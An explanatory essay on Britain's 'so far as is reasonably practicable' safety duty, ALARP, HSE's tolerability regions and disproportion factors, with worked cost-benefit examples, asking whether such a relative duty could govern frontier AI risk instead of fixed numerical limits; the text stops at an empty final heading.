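# Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion as alternatives to fixed limits on AI risk

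## How does a duty to do what is reasonably practicable differ from a risk limit?

A risk limit is a fixed ceiling on the risk from a dangerous activity, such as "no member of the public may face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in any year". British safety law mostly imposes a duty instead. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. The statutory phrase for this is "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists more often say that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, once every measure that the duty requires is in place. The two phrases mean essentially the same thing, according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote mainly for its new staff.

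Suppose that a chemical store exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of death, and that a better valve would halve the danger. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the owner already complies and need not consider the valve. Under the relative duty, the owner has to weigh its cost against its benefit. The valve would prevent one death every 400 years on average. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which the regulator HSE explained how it reaches decisions, values preventing one expected death at about £1 million, so the valve's benefit comes to roughly £2,500 a year. If the valve costs £1,000 a year, the owner must fit it. If it costs £3,000, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would come out against it, but the duty would very probably still require it, because £3,000 is not grossly more than £2,500. At £500,000 a year, the owner can refuse. This example does not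 settle the multiple at which refusal becomes lawful, known as the disproportion factor. HSE does not accept the owner's ability to pay as a factor in the cost.

If the store were far more dangerous, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death for each neighbour, and every remaining improvement were absurdly expensive, the limit would close it. The duty on its own would let it stay open, because nothing reasonably practicable would remain to be done. So neither rule is always the stricter one. A limit guarantees everyone a minimum of protection but doesn't require cheap improvements once the risk is below it. The duty does require them, but it guarantees no particular level of safety, so the residual risk (the risk that remains after the chosen measures) could in principle be large.

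### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test comes from the death of Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, who was walking along an underground road in a coal mine when a large part of its side fell on him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and there was no sign of it on the surface. Timber supports would have held the side up, and the owners had put them along about half of the road, which was only 400 yards long. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless this was not reasonably practicable.

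*The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) reconstructs the arguments. The National Coal Board, the public body that had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, said that it could not have known about the defect. It also argued that if the law obliged it to timber this road, it would have to timber every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which would be an impossible burden. The other side replied that cost was no excuse, that the defence covered only unforeseeable mishaps and interference by outsiders, and that the court should not even hear evidence of what timbering would cost. The trial judge found for the Board.

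In 1949 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision without accepting the plaintiff's view of the law. All three judges agreed that cost could be a defence. Lord Justice Asquith gave the formula that British regulators still quote. He said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", and that the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice that the precautions would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has met the duty if he can show a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident.

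Asquith was building on *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*, decided a decade earlier. In that case, a repair had left the gearing of a mine machine unguarded for a few minutes, in a place where hardly anyone but the repairer was likely to come near it. Lord Atkin, speaking only for himself, thought the time, trouble and expense of any other protection were so disproportionate that the owners had a defence. Asquith added the word "gross", and courts have since argued about how much difference it makes. Another judge in *Edwards*, Lord Justice Tucker, described a sliding scale on which cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

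The Board lost because it had presented almost no evidence about either the risk or the cost. It had no figures for timbering the road in question, and no plan showing that it was securing its roads in order of priority and had not yet reached this one. Tucker suggested that such a plan might have been enough. Although the case is the leading authority on weighing risk against cost, it contains no such weighing. Gilles takes the thin evidence as a sign that both lawyers and judges were new to the task.

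The judges also disagreed about what to weigh, which the formula does not specify. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died. Tucker looked mainly at that part of the mine, but would also consider everything else the owner had to do. Asquith, as Gilles reads him, thought the sum covered all the roads in all the Board's mines, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would turn up. The choice matters a good deal because finishing the second half of a 400-yard road is a modest job, while lining every road in the national coal industry is the "stupendous undertaking" the trial judge had in mind.

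### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

Parliament made the same phrase central to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which is still the main law on the subject in Great Britain. The Act applies to "dutyholders", which HSE defines as the people or organisations that create the risk. The Act sets out what they must achieve and mostly leaves them to decide how.

The duty also changes who bears the burden of proof. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a defendant accused of failing to do something so far as is reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally carries the burden, and one Member of Parliament soon asked the government to change it. Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, records that the minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants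 would already have considered, as part of their duty, which means of protection were practicable. This is the same point Asquith made about timing. A dutyholder who did the calculation beforehand already has evidence to offer, which the Coal Board lacked because it had never done the calculation.

The duty is demanding largely because a dutyholder who wants to leave out a safety measure has to justify doing so. HSE's guidance to its staff says that dutyholders should adopt every measure unless the sacrifice involved would be grossly disproportionate, rather than simply balance costs against benefits. For example, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. HSE acknowledges that most real decisions fall somewhere between these cases and that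 no simple formula settles them. It also warns that ALARP does not mean zero risk, and that some accidents will happen even where a dutyholder has done everything the law requires.

### Three regions and their figures

Under this duty alone, the very dangerous chemical store could go on operating, but HSE applies the duty within a wider tolerability of risk framework, which does contain numbers. The framework began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the public have an account of nuclear risks. HSE responded in February 1988 with a document that compared them with other risks and described how it controlled them. In 2001 *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to work hazards in general.

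The framework sorts risks into three regions. For the risk that one person dies, the boundaries are these:

| Region | Yearly chance of death for one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, except for exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those figures and 1 in a million | The activity may go on if the risk is ALARP and the dutyholder keeps it under review |
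| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually press for more, but the legal duty still applies |

A "tolerable" risk here is one that society is willing to live with for the sake of some benefit, such as jobs or electricity, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. This is different from an "acceptable" risk. The duty applies in all three regions, so a dutyholder whose risk is below one in a million must still take a cheap precaution if one is available.

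HSE combines the two kinds of rule because each has drawbacks when used alone. Limits rest on equity, meaning each person's right to some level of protection regardless of what others gain. Relying only on limits tends to lead regulators to make worst-case assumptions and to require spending out of proportion to the benefit. Comparing costs and benefits rests on utility and sets no upper bound on risk, although HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits. The framework therefore relies mainly on equity for the highest risks and on utility for lower ones. It supplements both with a third principle, that firms should use state-of-the-art controls. HSE would not apply this principle alone because it could require a furniture maker to keep a workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

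The numerical limits matter less in practice than the table suggests. HSE calls them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. These were among the most dangerous kinds of work in the country, yet their average risk was less than a tenth of the limit for workers. HSE explains that it derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control. Public alarm about a hazard also tends to force action well before the risk to individuals reaches the limit. Most British workplaces are therefore so far below the limit that the relative duty determines what an employer has to do.

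HSE says that it still relies on the framework in its 2001 document, and that the framework and its principles have not changed. In June 2025 it announced a review of its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from the same period, and said that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### What a limit on AI risk would look like

The obvious way to apply the older industries' approach to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would be to set a numerical limit on risk. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A broader limit, with figures chosen only for illustration, might forbid any model with more than a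 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to an event that kills a thousand people. Either limit needs both a probability and a size of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state their maximum risk in this way, and it found one developer's references to "acceptable" risk vague. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise particular safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds stand in for risk without expressing how likely or how severe the harm would be.

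An absolute limit is hard to apply when nobody can check whether it has been met. British officials know the death rate in construction because they can count the deaths, but nobody can count catastrophes from AI models that do not yet exist. If competent analysts put the yearly chance of catastrophe anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, a developer cannot use a limit of 1 in 10,000 to decide whether to proceed. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base their decisions mainly on capabilities for now.

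There is also no agreed number to borrow from other fields. American aviation guidance, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites, allows a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. HSE's figures are per person per year, and they vary with the setting. Its general limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, but it advises against most new housing near a chemical plant where the risk exceeds 1 in 100,000. HSE reasons that refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing site safer, so the limit already reflects a comparison of costs. The value HSE places on preventing a death also varies. In 2001 it doubled its £1 million figure for deaths from cancer, on the view that people will pay more to avoid them.

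A relative duty looks attractive against this background because a developer may be able to say that a second round of security testing would roughly halve some danger, and what the testing would cost, without knowing how large the danger was. But Asquith's test weighs a quantity of risk against the cost of removing it. Halving a 1 in 100 chance of disaster removes ten thousand times as much risk as halving a 1 in a million chance, and a cost that is grossly disproportionate to the second reduction may be trivial compared with the first. Can a duty to do what is reasonably practicable then replace a fixed number in deciding how much risk from frontier AI to accept, or does applying the duty require such a number?

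## How is compliance judged when nobody does a calculation?

Employers and inspectors usually compare the precautions at a workplace with the ones people normally take for that kind of work, without putting a figure on the risk. HSE tells its staff that they can decide "the great majority of cases" by referring to "good practice". This is its term for standards of risk control that it has recognised as satisfying the law, provided that a dutyholder applies them properly and to the right kind of case. An inspector at the chemical store described earlier would first ask which valve the recognised standard for such stores specifies and whether the owner has fitted it, and would not need to work out how many deaths the valve would prevent.

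### From the hazard to the precaution

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), which inspectors still use, sets out the steps. A dutyholder first identifies the hazards and how they could hurt someone, then looks for the good practice that applies to them and adopts it. A dutyholder who prefers another method may use it, but has to satisfy HSE that the risk will be no greater. Finally, the dutyholder asks what else would reduce the risk, and does whatever is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide to the regulations on major accident hazards, put this last step to the operators of major chemical sites as two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

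Cost first matters at this last step, and even there common sense is usually enough to decide. HSE looks for a formal cost-benefit analysis only when the answer is unclear, which happens mostly in high-hazard industries and with new technology.

HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice. It warns inspectors not to treat a standard as compulsory merely because a few ambitious companies have adopted it, and it lets a company that has gone beyond good practice drop back to it. A new plant must meet current good practice from the start, but the owner of an existing plant has to bring it up to that standard only as far as is reasonably practicable, which may mean a partial upgrade.

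### Who decides what good practice is

HSE decides which practices to recognise after discussing them with employers, trade associations, unions, other government departments, safety professionals and suppliers, and it looks for a consensus. Before recognising a practice, HSE must be satisfied that whoever wrote it considered the risk, the cost and what is technically feasible. It prefers practices that remove a hazard or control it with physical engineering over those that rely on procedures or protective clothing.

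The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear sites in Great Britain, ranks sources of good practice by the weight they carry. Approved codes of practice come first. If a prosecutor proves that a company ignored a relevant part of one, the court will find against the company unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. Next come regulators' published guidance, then standards and guidance from bodies such as the British Standards Institution and trade federations, and finally well-established unwritten customs in an industry. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for its inspectors dated October 2025, describes good practice as a policy concept with no basis in legislation. A dutyholder may meet the duty by other means, and only a court can finally settle a dispute over whether it has.

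Somebody has usually weighed risk against cost already, for a whole class of cases. The committee that writes a standard for machine guards considers the danger and the expense once, and thousands of employers then follow the standard. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, explained that where good practice fully covers a hazard, the dutyholder need not consider costs or individual risk separately, because those who established the practice will have done so. This saves a lot of work, but employers inherit any mistake the committee made, and how well the practice works depends on how well it fits the hazard they face.

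### New and unusual hazards

Where there is no established practice, as in much of AI development, the dutyholder has to follow whatever partly relevant practice exists and then reason from first principles about what more to do. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says inspectors should expect this fuller demonstration for unusual work that does not yet have established good practice, and for work that could cause a disaster, such as running a petrochemical or nuclear plant. ONR likewise regards good practice as only a starting point for novel hazards. It expects the dutyholder to list the options, beginning with the safest, and to record why it rejected any of them.

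HSE becomes more cautious as the possible harm grows. Where an accident could have severe consequences, it gives more weight to sound engineering than to an argument that failure is improbable. In its withdrawn guidance on hazardous installations, HSE went further and expected companies to adopt any measure that looked reasonable if the uncertainty was large or the worst case could kill many people. A company could not avoid these measures by citing a low probability that nobody could check. This approach lets regulators and companies act under uncertainty without first agreeing on a number, although an inspector still has to judge which measures look reasonable.

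### Does good practice ratchet upward?

Standards can rise for good reason even if the hazard stays the same. A better alarm may become reasonably practicable when its price falls, and HSE lists falling costs and new technology among the proper reasons for good practice to change. But HSE calls it a fallacy that the law requires standards to rise continually. It also says inspectors should accept weaker controls if a hazard turns out to be less dangerous than people thought.

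*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) argued that the nuclear industry works differently in practice. John Fingleton led a taskforce that the Prime Minister had asked to find ways of building nuclear projects faster without making them less safe. He described a ratchet in which the newest plant and its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a given use) influence what inspectors regard as good practice. He said companies then treat that practice as compulsory, so the next plant starts from a higher level. Some people in the industry mistakenly call relevant good practice "regulatory good practice", which Fingleton thought was telling.

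Two of Fingleton's examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British assessment. Its spent fuel pool sits on the operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected and cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B as good practice, although that power station has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included two lifting systems, major changes to the building and a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton judged these grossly disproportionate and wrote that some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken a lot of time and money.

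In the other case, the designers added high-efficiency air filters to the exhausts of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton put the reduction in dose at one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he meant the limit for members of the public, 1 millisievert a year, the filters spare a person 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about 1/800 of the dose from a transatlantic flight. On the standard assumption, which he cites, that risk rises in proportion to dose, each millisievert adds about 0.005% to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. The filters would then lower that chance by about 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure.

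The cases support the ratchet only indirectly. In the fuel-pool dispute, inspectors tried to apply one design's standard to another but eventually failed, so the harm was delay rather than a permanently higher standard. Fingleton presents the filters as an example of companies giving in too easily because they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more than the extra equipment. The filters could become part of a ratchet if inspectors later treated them as the norm. Both accounts are hard to check because he kept the evidence behind his case studies out of the report so that people would speak openly.

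Better evidence comes from ONR's dose targets, which indicate when inspectors should stop pressing for improvement. The targets became stricter in 2006 to reflect the industry's falling average doses. Estimates of the risk had not changed significantly, according to ONR's account, which Fingleton quotes.

Some people who work with the system do not consider it excessive. Bishop (2025), who has assessed nuclear control systems, agreed in *Nuclear regulations in transition* that the taskforce's interim report made some valid points. But he had also seen an established principle work as intended, when a design was rejected because it would have let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, energy policy researchers at the University of Sussex, are more hostile to the reforms. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026),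 they argue that the government's drive to deregulate nuclear power rests on assumption and plays down safety risks.

Companies sometimes resist successfully. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles agreed with regulators and the industry, also encourages companies to avoid unnecessary work. If a practice is clearly relevant and regulators have accepted it elsewhere, a company may be able to rely on it without commissioning new studies.

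### ONR's 2026 policy

Fingleton proposed changing the legal test, and he also asked regulators to rewrite their guidance so that nobody could mistake it for a list of requirements. He wanted dutyholders to identify the relevant good practice, including practice from other dangerous industries such as aviation and oil. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (February 2026) announced a new team to clear up misunderstandings of the concept through workshops for inspectors and companies.

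ONR's new policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, followed at the end of September. It explains how inspectors may use established controls and standards to judge whether a company has met its duty. It repeats that good practice is a regulatory concept which the law does not prescribe, and lists possible sources ranging from approved codes to international practice and sectors outside nuclear power. ONR says the policy does not lower safety standards. When the policy was announced, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations for the wider reforms.

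Much of the policy restates guidance that ONR's inspectors already had in 2025. The ratchet that Fingleton describes arose under guidance of this kind because companies found it safer to comply than to argue, so stating their freedom more clearly will help only if they use it. ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, the main guidance its inspectors apply to safety cases. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

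### Reverse ALARP

Safety engineers use the term "reverse ALARP" for the argument that if cost can justify refusing a new safeguard, it can also justify removing an old one. Suppose the chemical store has an alarm system that costs £30,000 a year to maintain and provides a safety benefit worth £2,500 a year. If the store had never had the alarm, its owner could probably refuse to install it, because the cost is 12 times the benefit. The owner now proposes to switch it off for the same reason.

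HSE would not normally accept this. It starts from the current situation, with the alarm in place, and considers what more the owner could do. HSE says nobody may use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing standards and good practice. In its withdrawn guidance on hazardous installations, HSE said it would agree to relax controls only exceptionally, for example if a substance proved far less toxic than experts had believed or far fewer people were now at risk. Both examples involve a change in the danger. HSE read the duty to reduce risk as ruling out a cheaper option that gave less protection.

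A practical reason for this caution is that, according to the same guidance, estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the alarm's true benefit is ten times the owner's estimate, it is worth £25,000 a year, and the case for removing it nearly disappears. Under the rule, two identical stores may have to keep different equipment simply because one installed more in the past. HSE reduces this inconsistency by allowing a company to give up precautions that went beyond good practice, so the rule mainly protects the recognised standard, though it still makes standards easier to raise than to lower.

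### Has the regime made people safer?

Official statistics show that deaths at work in Great Britain have fallen by about four fifths since the year of the Health and Safety at Work Act, from 651 employees in 1974 to 124 workers in 2024/25. The later count also includes the self-employed. HSE puts the yearly risk of a fatal accident at work below 1 in 100,000, and credits its pursuit of continual improvement with giving Britain one of the best records in the world.

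The fall does not show how much the law contributed, because the kinds of work people do also changed, with coal mining, for example, almost disappearing. Imagine a country in which half the workers are miners, with a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of death, and half are clerks, with a 1 in 500,000 chance. If four fifths of the miners become clerks, deaths fall by more than three quarters even though no mine is safer. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would have to track death rates within the same jobs and compare them with rates in similar countries that have different laws.

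Even a comparison of deaths before and after 1974 would not isolate the effect of the reasonable practicability test, because the 1974 Act also created HSE and extended legal protection to many more workplaces. The test itself predates the Act, as the *Edwards* case shows.

The record is even less informative about the risk of catastrophe. Fingleton calls the nuclear sector's safety record excellent, and in October 2026 ONR's chief inspector said the sector was operating safely, though with variable performance. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), he also reported shortfalls in industrial safety at Sellafield and closer supervision of the Hartlepool power station. But a plant with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster has a 95% chance of running for 50 years without one, so we cannot tell from a clean record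 over that period whether a plant is that risky or a hundred times safer.

### Nimrod and compliance on paper

When accidents are too rare for a regulator to estimate their frequency, it depends heavily on the dutyholder's own reasoning, which can be a formality. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct.

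The Nimrod had a safety case, which was supposed to identify its hazards and show that the risks were tolerable and ALARP. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence over the preceding few years, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open, and the ministry signed off the safety case anyway. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

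The ministry was largely regulating itself, so the case is weaker evidence about industries that answer to HSE or ONR. But an outside regulator does not remove the temptation to write a safety case for whoever approves it. Sixteen years later, Fingleton urged the nuclear industry to return to writing safety cases for dutyholders' own use, instead of as a "paper exercise" for regulatory approval. He complained that companies added precautions and analysis to satisfy an inspector. The Nimrod team had instead overlooked a fatal defect, but in both cases the document had stopped helping the people responsible decide what to do about the danger.

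## How are disproportion factors chosen and used?

When good practice does not settle a case, a dutyholder can put money values on both sides and compare their ratio with a disproportion factor. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft that the regulator circulated to industry for comment, gives the rule. A company may refuse a measure only if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

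With a factor of 10, a measure that prevents £5,000 worth of harm is compulsory unless it costs more than £50,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis amounts to using a factor of 1. HSE does not let a company rely on this calculation alone, or use it to excuse an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

### What goes into the calculation

The benefit is the harm that the measure should prevent, expressed in money. For each kind of harm, the analyst multiplies four numbers:

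benefit = reduction in the yearly chance of the accident × years of operation × people harmed × value of preventing one such harm

The total covers deaths, injuries and illness, along with environmental damage where relevant. HSE also lets companies count an avoided evacuation or clean-up, and expects them to include any other risk that the measure reduces. If a measure creates new risks, HSE subtracts them from the benefit. For example, storing a toxic chemical in drums instead of one large tank protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who handle the drums.

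Analysts convert deaths into money using the value of preventing a fatality, which comes from research into what people would pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying. It does not put a price on any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would pay £2 million in total to prevent one expected death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2025 prices. This includes £1,694,000 for the human loss and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output and health care. Pipeline operators have made their own updates of HSE's older values. Goodfellow (2025), in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update*, arrived at about £2 million. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), uses £2.5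 million.

The years of operation matter because a safer valve protects people only while the plant is running. A valve fitted with five years left brings a fifth of the benefit it would bring over 25 years, so the operator of an old plant may be able to leave out equipment that a new plant must have.

Analysts also discount future sums, giving them less weight than present ones. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5% a year for costs but an effective 1.5% for safety benefits, because it assumes people will value safety about 2% more each year as they grow richer. A safety benefit of £1,000 a year for 25 years is worth about £20,700 today at 1.5%, but only £16,500 at 3.5%, so the lower rate favours precaution. Both rates still apply to the first 30 years under the Treasury's revised appraisal guidance of February 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*.

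Only the dutyholder's own costs count on the cost side of the ratio. These include installing, running and maintaining the equipment, training staff, and any business lost while the plant is shut for the work. HSE does not allow "gold plating", so a company cannot make a measure look too expensive by pricing a deluxe version. If an oil platform stops for a month, the oil is still in the ground, so the owner may count the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil. An owner whose argument relies heavily on lost production must also show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the conclusion.

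In HSE's method, the analyst subtracts savings from the cost instead of adding them to the benefit, which can change the result. Suppose a measure costs £100,000, prevents £10,000 worth of harm and saves the company £20,000 in repairs. The net cost is £80,000, or 8 times the benefit. If the analyst adds the saving to the benefit instead, the ratio is £100,000 to £30,000, or about 3.3. With a factor of 5, the company could refuse the measure under HSE's method but would have to take it under the alternative. HSE notes that some companies use the alternative, and that it can favour safety because the factor multiplies the savings too.

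### The explosion example

HSE illustrates the method by asking how much a company should be willing to spend to completely remove the danger of an explosion at a chemical plant. The explosion would kill 20 people and cause 40 major and 200 minor injuries. Its chance of happening is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the 25 years the plant will run.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit over 25 years |
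|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

Each benefit in the table is the number of people times the value, divided by 4,000. HSE then applied a factor of 10 because the consequences of such an explosion are severe, and concluded that the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

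HSE later published a version of the checklist with updated values. A death counts for £1,336,800, which Goodfellow gives as the 2003 figure, so the 20 deaths come to £6,684. The total benefit is about £9,300, and the most the company might have to spend is ten times that, about £93,000. A company that wants to use a smaller factor has to justify it.

These sums are small for an accident that would kill 20 people because the explosion is so unlikely. The expected toll over the plant's whole life is 0.005 deaths. UKOPA's *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* (2004) includes a complaint from one member of its working group that the example looked trivial, because the money would not pay for any significant improvement to most buildings, let alone remove the danger. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 10,000 a year, the company might have to spend £930,000.

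HSE asks companies to test their results against errors of this kind and warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Suppose a measure costs 20 times its estimated benefit and the disproportion factor is 10. If the accident could be three times as likely as the analyst thinks, the true ratio might be below 7, and HSE would not find the case for rejecting the measure compelling.

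The choice of method has a smaller effect. HSE's example leaves out discounting, which at 1.5% would lower the benefit from £9,300 to about £7,700 and the maximum spending to £77,000. Using the 2026 value for preventing a death would instead raise the benefit to £11,320, even counting only the deaths prevented.

### Where the factors come from

HSE traces its rules of thumb for disproportion factors to its own submission to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The submission proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE did not calculate the factor of 10 from data. Its nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point, and its inspectors of other hazardous installations adopted similar ones. HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider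 when deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no algorithm for deciding this itself.

HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations links the disproportion factor to the three regions of risk. For risks close to the broadly acceptable level, the minimum factor is 1, or possibly 2, because the estimates are so uncertain that a ratio of 2 may not really differ from 1. At the tolerability limit, the minimum is 10. Between these two levels, inspectors use professional judgement. Beyond the tolerability limit, the factor hardly matters because HSE expects companies to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost".

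The upper limit on the factor is less clear. According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely. Two years later, in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, HSE inspector Rushton (2006) told pipeline operators that the factor rarely exceeds about 30. Neither document explains its figure.

HSE's general principle is that a greater danger deserves a higher factor. UKOPA pointed out that this hides an extra aversion to large accidents. The benefit of preventing an accident already grows with the number of deaths, so raising the factor for the same reason counts them twice. Suppose two equally likely accidents would kill one person and 20 people, and the factor is 2 for the smaller accident and 10 for the larger. The company may have to spend up to 100 times as much to prevent the larger accident, although it would kill only 20 times as many people. The member who called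 the example trivial said that another HSE method did something similar by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.4, so that an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 631 single deaths. The member did not object to the extra weight itself, but wanted HSE to admit to it, because HSE described its framework as neutral between one large accident and many small ones.

The same member asked what factor HSE would use for a disaster like the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, if 20 deaths were already enough for the maximum of 10. The required spending would still rise with the death toll, but the factor would stay at 10. The member's own company had concluded that the conventional calculation did not work. The company started near the top of HSE's range and was stricter for worse potential accidents.

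### Pipelines, rail, Irish energy and Australian dams

Guidance in other sectors also sets the factor above 1, though by different amounts. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 for pipeline operators that don't already have their own. In a fictional example from its guide, extra patrols on a suburban gas pipeline would cost £2,700 a year and prevent 0.000264 expected deaths a year. That is £10.2 million per death prevented, or 4.1 times the £2.5 million at which UKOPA values preventing a death. Laying protective slabs over 100 metres of the pipe has a ratio of 3.4. Both ratios are well below 10, so the operator has not yet reduced the risk to ALARP.

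On a rural stretch, replacing the pipe with a thicker one has a ratio of 24.9, which UKOPA considers grossly disproportionate. Slabs have a ratio of 10.1, which UKOPA calls borderline, and it tells the operator to review the assumptions. One assumption is that the £375,000 cost of the slabs is spread evenly over 40 years, without discounting costs or benefits. If the operator instead pays at the start and discounts the later safety benefits at HSE's 1.5%, the ratio rises to about 13.6 and the slabs are no longer borderline.

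Ireland comes closest to a fixed rule. Its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, makes the method compulsory, as UKOPA explains. A company cannot refuse a measure unless the cost is at least twice the benefit, and it needs a robust justification for refusing if the ratio is below 10. The regulator values preventing a death at at least €3.1 million, based on accident costs calculated by the national transport agency.

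RSSB, the safety and standards body for Britain's railways, calculates the benefit by multiplying the expected reduction in risk by the value of preventing a fatality. It uses the same test of gross disproportion, which implies a factor above 1 but does not specify one. In 2025 ORR, the rail regulator, found that the industry was inconsistent in how it tested reasonable practicability. A year later ORR reported that RSSB had updated its guidance and its cost-benefit analysis tool, and had launched an online course.

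Bowles (2003), in *ALARP Evaluation*, proposed factors for Australian dams that were borrowed from Britain. He had heard of oral guidance from a former head of HSE that called for a factor of at least 10 where the yearly chance of death is 1 in 10,000, and at least 3 where it is 1 in a million. The second figure is higher than the 1 or 2 in HSE's written guidance. Bowles drew a straight line between the two points on a chart, which gives a factor of about 6.5 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. He presented this as a suggestion at a conference and advised dam owners not to treat it as a rule.

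Bowles gives the example of a dam whose failure would kill 100 people and cause $300 million of economic damage. A $3 million repair would cut the yearly chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. At an annual rate of 6.75%, the repair costs $202,500 a year, and the expected saving in economic damage offsets $28,500 of that. The remaining $174,000 prevents 0.0095 expected deaths a year, which is $18.3 million per death prevented. This is 6.1 times the $3 million he assumed as the value of preventing a fatality. His line sets the factor at 10 for this level of risk, so the owner should do the repair, whereas a factor of 3 would allow the owner to refuse.

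### Deriving a factor step by step

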